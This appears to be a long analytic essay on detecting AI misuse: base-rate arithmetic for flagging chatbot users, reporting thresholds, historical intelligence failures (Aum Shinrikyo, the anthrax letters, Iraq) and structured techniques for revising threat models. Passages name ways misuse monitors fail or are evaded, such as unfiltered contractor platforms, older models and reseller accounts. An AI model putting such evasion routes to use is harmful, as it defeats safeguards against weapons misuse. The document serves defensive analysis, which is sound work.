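OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context and that a smaller number go on to an in-depth investigation. Suppose the staff pass on 90% of the real attackers and dismiss 99% of the harmless users. The investigators then also keep 90% of the attackers who reach them, but they can dismiss only 80% of the harmless users, because the ones still on the list are those who look most dangerous.

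| Stage | Attackers still flagged | Other people still flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated filter | 99 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Human review | 89 | 12,000 | 1 in 136 |
| In-depth investigation | 80 | 2,400 | 1 in 31 |

The filter's wrong flags matter far more than its misses. Catching every attacker instead of 99% would add one correct flag, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would keep more than a million harmless users from being flagged.

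Human review can fix much of this. At five minutes per flag, the first review would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 full-time staff for a year, which a large AI company can afford. It would reduce an unmanageable list to one that specialists could work through.

But reviewers never see the attackers whom the filter misses, and each review misses a few more. The 99% figure also assumes that all 100 attackers reveal something to the chatbot. If only 40 did, even a perfect filter would find at most 40, and we could infer little about the other 60 from a lack of flags, as with the silent monitor in the opening section.

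Reviewers also see only the conversations, while police may know more about the user. Castanet reports that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. They had also seized guns there within the previous two years and later returned them to their owner. An account with a one in 31 chance of belonging to an attacker might look much more alarming to an officer who knew about guns at the user's home, or much less alarming to one who knew that the user wrote crime novels.

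### Telling a threat from talk

Behavioural threat assessment means judging whether a person is moving towards violence. Its practitioners distinguish making a threat from posing one. A teenager who shouts "I'll kill you" in an argument has made a threat but may not be dangerous, while someone quietly preparing an attack may never threaten anybody.

The Safe School Initiative, a 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 attacks on American schools. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. A filter that flagged only explicit threats would probably miss many attackers. The study also suggests that friends are often better placed than software to raise the alarm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar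 discussed her plans online for about three months with a man they have charged with conspiracy.

Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested a method for sorting threats in Virginia schools in 2004. School teams assessed 188 threats and judged about 70% of them "transient", meaning the student had spoken in anger or as a joke and had no lasting intention to hurt anyone. The rest were "substantive" and called for protective action. The teams could talk to the student and witnesses before deciding. The same judgement is much harder for a reviewer at an AI company, who has only the text.

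But reviewers can look for changes over time. In 2012, the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues described eight warning behaviours, including a growing fixation on a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers, telling others of an intent to attack, and research or preparation. One user might spend an evening writing a gory scene for a novel, while another returns for weeks to past school shootings, then to a personal grievance, and then to how to get a gun. A filter that scores each message separately might rank the novelist as more dangerous. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs across long conversations, and that its reviewers consider patterns of behaviour.

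Much of this research starts with known attackers and looks back, which seriously limits its use as a guide to screening. It can show that most attackers told someone, but not what share of people who say such things go on to attack. CityNews reports that Van Rootselaar had posted about psychotic breaks, childhood traumas and an interest in mass shooters, but many people who will never hurt anyone have written similar things.

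### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for a lower threshold is that missing an attacker, who may kill eight people, is much worse than an unnecessary police visit, which is unpleasant. A report can therefore be worth making even if it is probably wrong, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds although most alarms are false.

In the illustrative figures, if a company reported everyone left after the first human review instead of waiting for the in-depth investigation, it would name about nine more attackers and 9,600 more harmless people. That is more than 1,000 harmless people for each additional attacker, and the police might not stop the attacks. This might be reasonable if each report led only to an officer checking records and perhaps phoning the family, but it would be much harder to defend if each one sent armed officers to the door.

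A company that reports a user to the police doesn't control what happens next. A wrongful report could lead to a forced hospital admission or a violent encounter with the police. A global service would also need different rules for different countries, since some governments would use reports of "violent" conversations against their critics.

A lower threshold for reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with frightening thoughts of violence might stop mentioning them, or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Therapists in many American states face a similar problem because the law requires them to warn people whom a patient threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided the subject. Comparisons between states can't fully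 separate the effect of a law from other differences, and results for therapists may not apply to chatbots, but the estimate suggests that compulsory reporting can backfire.

Canada's government has proposed chatbot rules that would not require companies to report users to the police. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available. Companies would have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying police and how often they did so.

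British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, thought the bill fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). A House committee was still studying the bill on 19 November (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital*, 2026).

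An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, raises the opposite objection. It argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies strong incentives to err on the side of compliance. This is a fair concern even without a duty to report, because a company is more likely to be punished for ignoring a conversation than for reporting a harmless user.

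A sensible compromise would be to stop requiring that the danger be imminent, but to refer only cases that specialists have investigated. The police would then start with a records check unless the danger is urgent. The bill's wording for the disclosures already leaves out imminence and refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

Counting notifications won't show whether a threshold is right, though. Police could tell companies whether each report led them to a weapon, a plan or nothing, and companies could publish the totals. Some reports would remain ambiguous, because police can't always tell whether an attack would have happened without the report. But OpenAI would at least learn whether its reports are closer to one in 31 or one in 12,000.

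## Three intelligence failures: Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and Iraq

After an attack, investigators can usually find warnings that someone missed, but the people who judged those warnings beforehand saw them among many others that led nowhere. In three well-documented cases, officials got such judgements wrong in different ways. American agencies overlooked a Japanese cult that was making nerve gas. The FBI spent years on the wrong suspect after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. In 2002, American and British intelligence told their governments that Iraq had weapons it did not have.

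### A rich cult that American agencies overlooked

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, counts 12 dead and 5,500 injured. Schreiber (2026), a journalist who was already collecting material on the cult that winter, puts the number of deaths at 14.

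Aum Shinrikyo was conspicuous. Its leader, the former yoga teacher Shoko Asahara, published books predicting Armageddon and ran for parliament. In 1989, the Tokyo government recognised the cult as a religious corporation, which gave it tax breaks and near-immunity from official scrutiny. Over the next six years its assets grew from about $4.3 million to more than $1 billion. It recruited scientists in Japan and Russia and bought a Russian military helicopter.

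Yet the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that no American intelligence or law enforcement agency had considered the cult dangerous. One counterterrorism officer admitted that "they simply were not on anybody's radar screen". The agencies were apparently concentrating on state weapons programmes.

American export rules had the same weakness. The Commerce Department prohibited sales of a laser measuring system with uses in nuclear weapons work to countries such as Libya, Iran and North Korea. When the cult tried to buy one in 1993, the buyer was in Japan, a friendly country. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted, about another product, that restrictions on countries don't affect a dangerous group based somewhere else. The laser system's manufacturer became suspicious anyway and contacted the licensing authorities, and the sale fell through, but nobody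 in government seems to have connected the company's suspicion with anything else about the cult.

The Japanese police had much more evidence. The Senate staff's chronology of the cult's crimes makes the subway attack look almost inevitable, but the staff also note that most of these incidents became public only afterwards. The table separates what people could see at the time from what they learned later.

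| Date | Visible at the time | Learned after the subway attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | relatives of recruits alleged kidnapping and assault; a lawyer acting against the cult vanished with his wife and baby, leaving a cult badge in their home | cult members had murdered all three |
| June 1993 | about 100 people complained of fumes from a building in Tokyo | the cult had been trying to spread anthrax |
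| June 1994 | sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto | the cult was targeting three judges who were hearing a case against it |
| July 1994 | a strange smell spread near the cult's compound, and the cult refused to let the police in | the cult then destroyed the vehicle it had used in Matsumoto |
| November 1994 | a police laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from near a cult building | the cult's chief chemist admitted making the gas used in Matsumoto |

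After the Matsumoto attack, suspicion first fell on a local man, a former chemical salesman, but the chemicals in his home could not have produced the gas. Schreiber reports that the prefecture's police took only a month to trace purchases of raw materials for sarin to one of the cult's front companies. In October, a detective disguised as a hiker collected the soil. Several police forces then agreed to search the cult's buildings at the same time. Four days before the subway attack, while they were still preparing, a magazine reported that a raid was likely by early May. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the Japanese police had evidence that the cult's leaders ordered the attack to disrupt the coming searches.

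American agencies had therefore left the cult off their list of threats. The Japanese police had identified it as a threat by late 1994 but moved too slowly. Some of the police's caution came from Japan's 1947 law on religious corporations, which was passed in reaction to the imperial government's persecution of religious groups and barred officials from investigating a group's "religious activities or doctrine". The police could still investigate crimes, but the government was reluctant to investigate religions at all.

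Caution about religious freedom doesn't explain every lapse, though. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that police took samples after the complaints of 1993 but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The need to find out what had landed on the neighbours was reason enough to test them, even without a theory about a doomsday cult.

### Why the cult's biological weapons failed

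The cult's biological weapons did not work, so the neighbours in 1993 noticed nothing worse than a bad smell. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the results.

The cult had buildings, millions of dollars and a programme head who had done doctoral research on viruses. But it was trying to use bacteria, and he had little practical experience with them. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought trained chemists could get further by following a recipe. The cult probably never obtained a strain capable of doing serious harm. Bleek argues that even with such a strain, it would probably have failed to produce the bacteria,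 and that if it had produced them, it would have struggled to spread them.

Bad management made this worse. The leaders had short attention spans and took little interest in technical problems. In 1990, they dismantled their laboratories because arrests for land fraud led them to expect a raid. They later began mass production without evidence that the product worked, and continued even after members had accidentally inhaled it and stayed well.

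This history supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that weapons programmes depend on practical skill and competent organisation. But it is one very strange case, and Bleek warns that a later group might be less inept. The cult was also still dangerous after its biological weapons failed. An analyst who discovered the failed attacks in 1993 might have dismissed its members as cranks, a year before the cult killed people with sarin in Matsumoto. Asahara himself concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

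### Steven Hatfill, Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 made 22 people ill and killed five of them, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). By the following summer, the FBI was focusing on Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest" in August 2002. Agents searched his flat in front of television cameras and followed him for months, and he lost his university job. Prosecutors never charged him. In 2008, the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million, and the Justice Department then cleared him.

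Hatfill was a reasonable person to investigate. He knew a great deal about biological weapons and had written an unpublished novel about a biological attack. But he had worked on viruses, while anthrax is caused by a bacterium, and the FBI never produced physical evidence connecting him to the letters.

Suppose 1,000 people had the necessary expertise and one of them was guilty. Suppose also that a suspicious profile of this kind would fit a guilty person half the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. About 20 innocent people would fit the profile, and anyone who fit it would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of being guilty. If investigators watch one of those people for a year, they will collect plenty of odd facts about him. These facts will seem to strengthen the case, but a year spent watching any of the others might have turned up just as many.

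Meanwhile, genetic analysis was leading the FBI to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same Army laboratory. Ivins had helped the FBI examine spores from one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had carried out the attacks alone and closed the case in early 2010.

The department cited rare genetic variants that the spores in the letters shared with the contents of a flask in Ivins's care. It also cited the unusual night hours he had worked in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted. Investigators also believed that he had given them a misleading sample from the flask.

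The National Research Council then reviewed the science at the FBI's request. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI had correctly identified the strain, but that the scientific evidence alone could not support "a definitive conclusion about the origins of the anthrax". According to The Washington Times (2011), the data had provided leads but could not rule out other sources. The committee did not decide whether Ivins was guilty, so its finding does not clear him. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had relied on the whole investigation.

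Two links in the case against Ivins remain disputed. The first is between the letters and the flask, which the committee thought was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The second is between the flask and Ivins, because colleagues also had access to its contents. The FBI says it investigated those people and ruled them out, but no defence lawyer got to challenge this in court. Nobody saw Ivins prepare the spores or post the letters, and some of his colleagues doubted that he could have done the work unnoticed.

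The case against Ivins is still much stronger than the one against Hatfill ever was, because it includes physical evidence. But it partly depends on the FBI having correctly eliminated everyone else, and the bureau's long pursuit of Hatfill is a reason to check that work. The pursuit damaged Hatfill's life, and if Ivins was guilty, it also meant that he kept his job at a laboratory full of dangerous organisms for years while investigators watched someone else.

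### Weapons that Iraq did not have

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, usually known as the WMD Commission, called this "a major intelligence failure" and said the agencies had handled the evidence badly as well as reaching the wrong answer.

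The agencies started with a plausible suspicion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and repeatedly deceived inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that his nuclear programme was much further along than Western intelligence had believed. RFE/RL reports that Silberman, asked how the agencies could have been so wrong in 2002, pointed to old assumptions from that war. The agencies had little new information, and they interpreted what they had by assuming that Saddam was still pursuing weapons, an assumption that almost any evidence could fit.

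| Observation | How analysts tended to read it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq could not account for all its old weapons | it had hidden some | it had destroyed them in 1991 and kept poor records |
| Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes | it wanted them to enrich uranium | it wanted them for ordinary rockets |
| Iraq obstructed inspectors | it was protecting weapons | Saddam wanted to protect his own security and keep Iran guessing |
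| Searches found little or nothing | Iraq was good at hiding things | there was little or nothing to find |

The explanations on the right turned out to be largely correct, and analysts knew about some of them at the time. Experts at the US Department of Energy, for example, argued that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The WMD Commission concluded that the agencies had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and had explained away evidence suggesting it had none.

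The reasoning vets use to show that a herd is free of disease also explains the error in the last row of the table. If an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and Iraq could hide them from a round of inspections 80% of the time, five independent rounds that find nothing should lower the estimate to about 75%. If Iraq could hide the weapons every time, the estimate would stay at 90%. An empty search can therefore leave the analyst's belief unchanged, but it should never strengthen it. Analysts who treated a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful deception made this mistake. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in more than 700 inspections before the war, but the agencies did not revise their main conclusions.

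The agencies also trusted sources they should not have. The most notorious was an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American analysts relied heavily on his account, even though American officials had barely met him. He later admitted making it up.

Britain's inquiry, led by the former civil servant Lord Butler, found similar weaknesses. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reports that the inquiry considered the intelligence available in March 2002 "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaking UN disarmament resolutions. MI6 later judged key claims from its agents in Iraq unreliable and withdrew them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), Butler found that British intelligence had exaggerated the threat but that Tony Blair's government had not deliberately misled the public.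 Blair's critics called the report a whitewash.

### How reasonable the mistake was

In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) reviewed the official American and British reports on Iraq. He accepted many of their criticisms but thought they made the right answer look too easy, and he doubted that better analysis of the same evidence would have led to the opposite conclusion. In a later book, reviewed in the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, he called the belief that Saddam had weapons "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives".

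An analyst who concluded in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction would have had to explain why Saddam was risking his rule and his life by behaving as if he had them. Investigators concluded after the war that he had wanted Iran to fear him and had not really expected the Americans to invade. An analyst who suggested this before the war would have had very little evidence. Most Western analysts assumed that a leader with nothing to hide would cooperate fully with inspectors, as they would have done in his place.

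Jervis considered the agencies' certainty the worse fault. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, called the case a "slam dunk". The agencies' own estimate was more modest in places, and The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* quotes one such statement: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." In a letter to President Bush, quoted in Peterson's *Intelligence and the Invasion of Iraq*, the WMD Commission blamed the agencies for not making clear how much of their analysis was assumption.

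Jervis argues persuasively that the best guess in 2002 was that Iraq had weapons, but the difference between probable and certain matters a great deal when governments are deciding whether to go to war. If the agencies had told Bush that Iraq probably had weapons, that this was mostly an inference from Saddam's past, and that a few months of inspections could test it, he would have had a reason to wait, though he might have invaded anyway. Jervis's argument is also less convincing for early 2003, when inspectors were visiting suspected sites and finding almost nothing.

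### Three errors that need different corrections

American agencies failed to consider Aum Shinrikyo. More careful work on Libya or North Korea would not have helped, because Aum was a religious group in an allied country. After the anthrax letters, the FBI did consider the laboratory where it later decided the culprit worked, but it fixed on one man there before the evidence justified it. It needed to keep comparing him with other suspects. On Iraq, analysts were looking at the right country and had thought of the right kinds of weapons, but they had not decided what they would expect to see if the weapons did not exist, so nothing they saw could change their minds.

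Correcting one of these errors can encourage another. After Aum Shinrikyo, it made sense to imagine more dangerous actors and take thin evidence about them seriously. On Iraq, analysts were already doing both, with very thin evidence. Agencies now have set procedures for questioning their assumptions, but a procedure for thinking of new enemies would have done little to help Steven Hatfill, whom the FBI wrongly suspected of sending the anthrax letters.

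Overcorrection happened more than once. Western intelligence had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and Butler's inquiry found that over-reaction to past errors had influenced later assessments. The Tokyo attack also helped prompt alarming forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. The deadliest bioterrorist attack in the 25 years after Tokyo was the anthrax letters, which killed five people.

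Hiring more experts is another common response to failure. The Senate staff asked whether American intelligence needed more people trained in biology, chemistry and nuclear physics. But Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA first published in 1999, argues that expertise does not protect analysts from the usual mistakes and can make them worse by adding confidence. His argument fits the people who had studied Saddam for a decade better than it fits the dispute over the aluminium tubes, where less specialised analysts overrode the Department of Energy's specialists, who were right.

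### Hindsight and the groups that did nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked how likely each possible ending had been. People generally gave a higher probability to whichever ending he had told them, and they mostly didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them.

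The same thing can happen to anyone who reads about Aum Shinrikyo. By 1995, Japan had recognised about 200,000 religious groups under a 1947 law, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes the vast majority of them as law-abiding. If only 1% had predicted the end of the world, police who treated such predictions as a warning would have had 2,000 groups to investigate. In a magazine article that was almost ready to print when the subway attack happened, the journalist Andrew Marshall had written that prophets of Armageddon were "a dime a dozen" in Japan.

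Marshall knew about most of the public evidence, including the missing lawyer, the traces of sarin and a sermon in which Asahara had talked about poison gas two months before Matsumoto. He thought the cult was probably responsible but wondered whether it would really "commit mass murder" to change the verdict in a civil case. Its members later confessed to that motive. An American weapons expert, Kyle Olson, had warned that January in a Japanese magazine that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to gas. He deserves credit, but readers remember his warning because it came true, and nobody has counted the similar articles about attacks that never happened.

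The other two cases also look different once the false leads and the correct suspicions are included. The FBI conducted more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches in its anthrax investigation, so nearly all the people it looked into must have been innocent. In Iraq's case, the suspicion that a hostile dictator was hiding a weapons programme had been correct about Saddam himself in 1991, and it was correct about Libya, which admitted to a secret nuclear programme in December 2003. An analyst who always dismissed such suspicions for lack of proof would have been right about Iraq in 2002 but wrong about Iraq in 1991 and about Libya.

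Even allowing for hindsight bias, police could have investigated Aum Shinrikyo much more thoroughly in 1989, because very few religious groups had relatives alleging kidnapping and an opponent who had vanished with his family. They didn't need to foresee a gas attack to do so. By November 1994, they also had evidence of sarin that practically no harmless group could have left, since sarin has no ordinary use.

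Inquiries could help by also studying cases in which no harm followed. The Senate staff looked closely at one cult that turned to mass murder. To learn how well a particular warning sign predicted violence, they would also have needed to find other groups with the same sign and count how many never hurt anyone.

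## Which intelligence methods help revise a threat model for AI misuse

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, set procedures for identifying assumptions and alternative explanations. Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed these techniques for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016). None of the agencies whose staff they interviewed routinely measured whether the techniques improved the analysis.

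Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of finished intelligence reports. The minority that used a technique covered a wider range of possible outcomes than the others, though readers couldn't always follow the reasoning. This is weak evidence, because analysts with more time may have been more likely both to use a technique and to think of more outcomes.

AI companies that adopt these methods are therefore relying on largely untested techniques. They can still choose among the methods, which target different errors, and some suit AI misuse much better than others.

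### Checking assumptions

In a key assumptions check, a team writes down a conclusion, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, and asks how it knows each one is true. The check is meant to expose beliefs so familiar that nobody states them, such as the assumption that Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors only if he had weapons of mass destruction.

Suppose a developer had concluded in May 2025 that a beginner could not get unfiltered help with biology from its models. That conclusion depends on at least four assumptions:

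- the filter recognises the requests a beginner would make;
- the filter runs on every route to the model;
- the company has properly vetted everyone with unfiltered access;
- beginners can't find a way to switch the filter off.

At Anthropic, the filter was not running on the contractors' platforms, and many of the vendors' checks were too weak to stop a beginner. Asking for evidence of the assumptions might have revealed this where writing them down would not, because someone would have had to find the engineers who ran those platforms.

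Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique corrects the error it is meant to correct. A reviewer often can't tell from the finished report whether anyone did an assumptions check. The team may also mistake the assumption that matters for a fact and leave it out of the check. Including people who run the systems and someone from outside the team should reduce that risk but won't remove it.

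The check still probably gives the most benefit for the effort of the five methods. It can take as little as an afternoon, and a developer can test many of its assumptions directly, for example by sending a test message through every route to its model. American analysts had no such experiment to show whether Saddam was bluffing. For the check to work, each assumption needs a named owner, a test and the date of the last result. Zhang's attacker profiles supply some of the questions to ask about the actor, but the company has to add its own about access.

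### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst drops evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, adds up only the inconsistencies, and judges the explanation with the fewest to be the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

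Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of training and used ACH. The others used any approach they liked and were trained afterwards. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his language, along with how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' theorem, assuming the facts were independent, the most likely tribe had a 46% chance and the next a 31% chance.

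| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(The totals vary because some of the untrained analysts left too little working to classify.)

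Neither group did much better than guessing, which would achieve 25%. Because the groups were so small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 24 percentage points in favour of the untrained analysts to 29 points in favour of the trained ones. Just five of the trained analysts followed the central rule of counting only inconsistencies.

The analysts also gave each tribe a probability, and the researchers published those results separately. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained one. The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

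ACH ignores supporting evidence, which is a serious flaw. An explanation with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it ranks below an explanation with no support and one weak piece of evidence against it. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was to begin with, which is probably why so few of the trained analysts used the population figures.

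Other experiments also give ACH little support. Lehner and Adelman's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis, though the experiment had 24 participants and the professionals showed less bias to start with. Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) found no evidence that ACH improves probability judgements. The intelligence scholar Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to British analysts, using a scenario adapted from the Iraq case, and found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias. Her experiment had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one, so ACH could still have a modest benefit. The best result comes from a study of American military analysts published in 2000,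 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another.

Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, defends structured techniques in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He argues that their main purpose is to make reasoning visible, and that critics who ask for greater accuracy misunderstand this. Visible reasoning lets a commander see what an assessment rests on and lets reviewers later learn from its mistakes. He also suggests that structured analysis may be why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine when French and German analysts did not. That is hard to judge, because the countries may also have had different sources.

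His argument about transparency is better, but the experiment counts against it too. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, so a reviewer who checked those tables would not have seen the reasons for their conclusions. A supervisor could partly fix this by asking analysts to explain any mismatch.

An AI company should keep the table, because it seems to help people notice which evidence is useful, but drop the scoring rule. Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as one alternative. The analyst estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true, instead of marking it "consistent" or "inconsistent".

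### Three explanations for a silent monitor

A developer's monitor might go a year without finding a beginner who wants help with a biological weapon. This could be because nobody is trying, because those who try use open-weight models, or because they use the developer's own platform and the monitor misses them.

The figures in the table are illustrative. Each middle column gives the chance of each finding if that column's explanation were true. The three explanations start at 60%, 25% and 15%, and the last column gives their probabilities after each finding, in the same order.

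| Finding | Nobody tries | They use open-weight models | The monitor misses them | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts for a year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 / 25 / 15 |
| Testers pose as beginners, and the monitor catches few of them | 30% | 30% | 90% | 46 / 19 / 35 |
| Laboratory suppliers report suspicious orders from people with no laboratory | 5% | 40% | 40% | 10 / 32 / 58 |
| Forum members discuss using open-weight models for this purpose | 5% | 50% | 20% | 2 / 57 / 41 |

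To update the estimates, the analyst multiplies each starting figure by the chance of the finding, then divides each product by their total so that the new estimates add up to 100%. For the testers, the products are 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135. The products add up to 0.39, so the new estimates are 46%, 19% and 35%.

The year of silence doesn't help the analyst choose among the three explanations, because all three predict it. The poor test result makes a faulty monitor more likely. The suppliers' reports make it hard to believe that nobody is trying, but they don't help the analyst choose between the other two explanations. The forum discussions make open-weight models the most likely explanation.

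If the monitor had instead caught most of the testers, the estimates after that test would have been 69%, 29% and 2%. The developer could then be fairly confident that its monitor worked. But "nobody tries" would still be 2.4 times as likely as "they use open-weight models", as it was before the test. Even a perfect monitor can't tell those two explanations apart, because neither leaves a trace on the platform. The evidence has to come from outside the platform, such as from suppliers, forums or the police.

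A better filter would help if the monitor is failing to detect people who misuse the developer's model, but it would do nothing about people who use open-weight models instead. If they are the problem, the developer might do better to spend its money helping suppliers recognise suspicious customers.

A real team would need more columns, including one for rival companies' services, and would have to allow for several explanations being true at once. The findings may also overlap. If the suspicious customers and the forum members are the same people, the analyst shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence. The percentages are guesses, so the team should try other plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes. In this example it might, because the last two explanations are so close.

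### Indicators and warning

Indicators are observable events that analysts choose in advance and check at set times to notice a trend before it becomes obvious. Gustafson adds that they counter hindsight bias, because they leave a record of what people expected.

Good indicators are hard to write. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, 18 of the trained analysts proposed a total of 68 indicators. Of these, 22 would have supported the analyst's conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances. Indicators that can count either way can lead to the same mistake as over Iraq, where analysts could read even an empty site as a sign of skilful hiding.

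Suppose a developer is about to tighten the biology filter on its newest model and suspects that some trained researchers will try to get around it. Its investigators could first write down what evasion would look like. Blocked projects might reappear on the company's older models, as in the bird flu case, or continue from a reseller's account. The investigators could agree that if more than a fifth of the blocked projects turn up elsewhere within a month, they will stop assuming that weaker filters are safe on the older models. They should also decide what would count against their suspicion, such as most of the blocked users applying for verified access.

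Indicators for AI misuse go out of date quickly. Beginners may be detectable because they ask basic questions, but they may ask fewer of them when a model can do more of the work unaided. Publishing a list of indicators would also tell attackers what to avoid. A company could instead give the list to an outside evaluator in advance, so that the evaluator can check whether the company acted when an indicator appeared.

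### Red teams and rival teams

A red team plays the attacker, while a rival team studies the same evidence as the original analysts and argues for a different conclusion. Both are meant to counter groupthink and mirror-imaging.

According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies have found that assigning someone to play devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make a group re-examine its assumptions and sometimes makes it more confident in its original view. People may feel they have dealt with the objections once they have listened to them. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

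Sincere dissenters can be badly wrong, though. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the Soviet threat. Its members were chosen for their hawkish views, and many of their claims turned out to be exaggerated. The panel suggested that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet way of detecting submarines might mean that the Soviets had already deployed one. A rival team is useful for finding alternatives, but its conclusions need as much checking as anyone else's.

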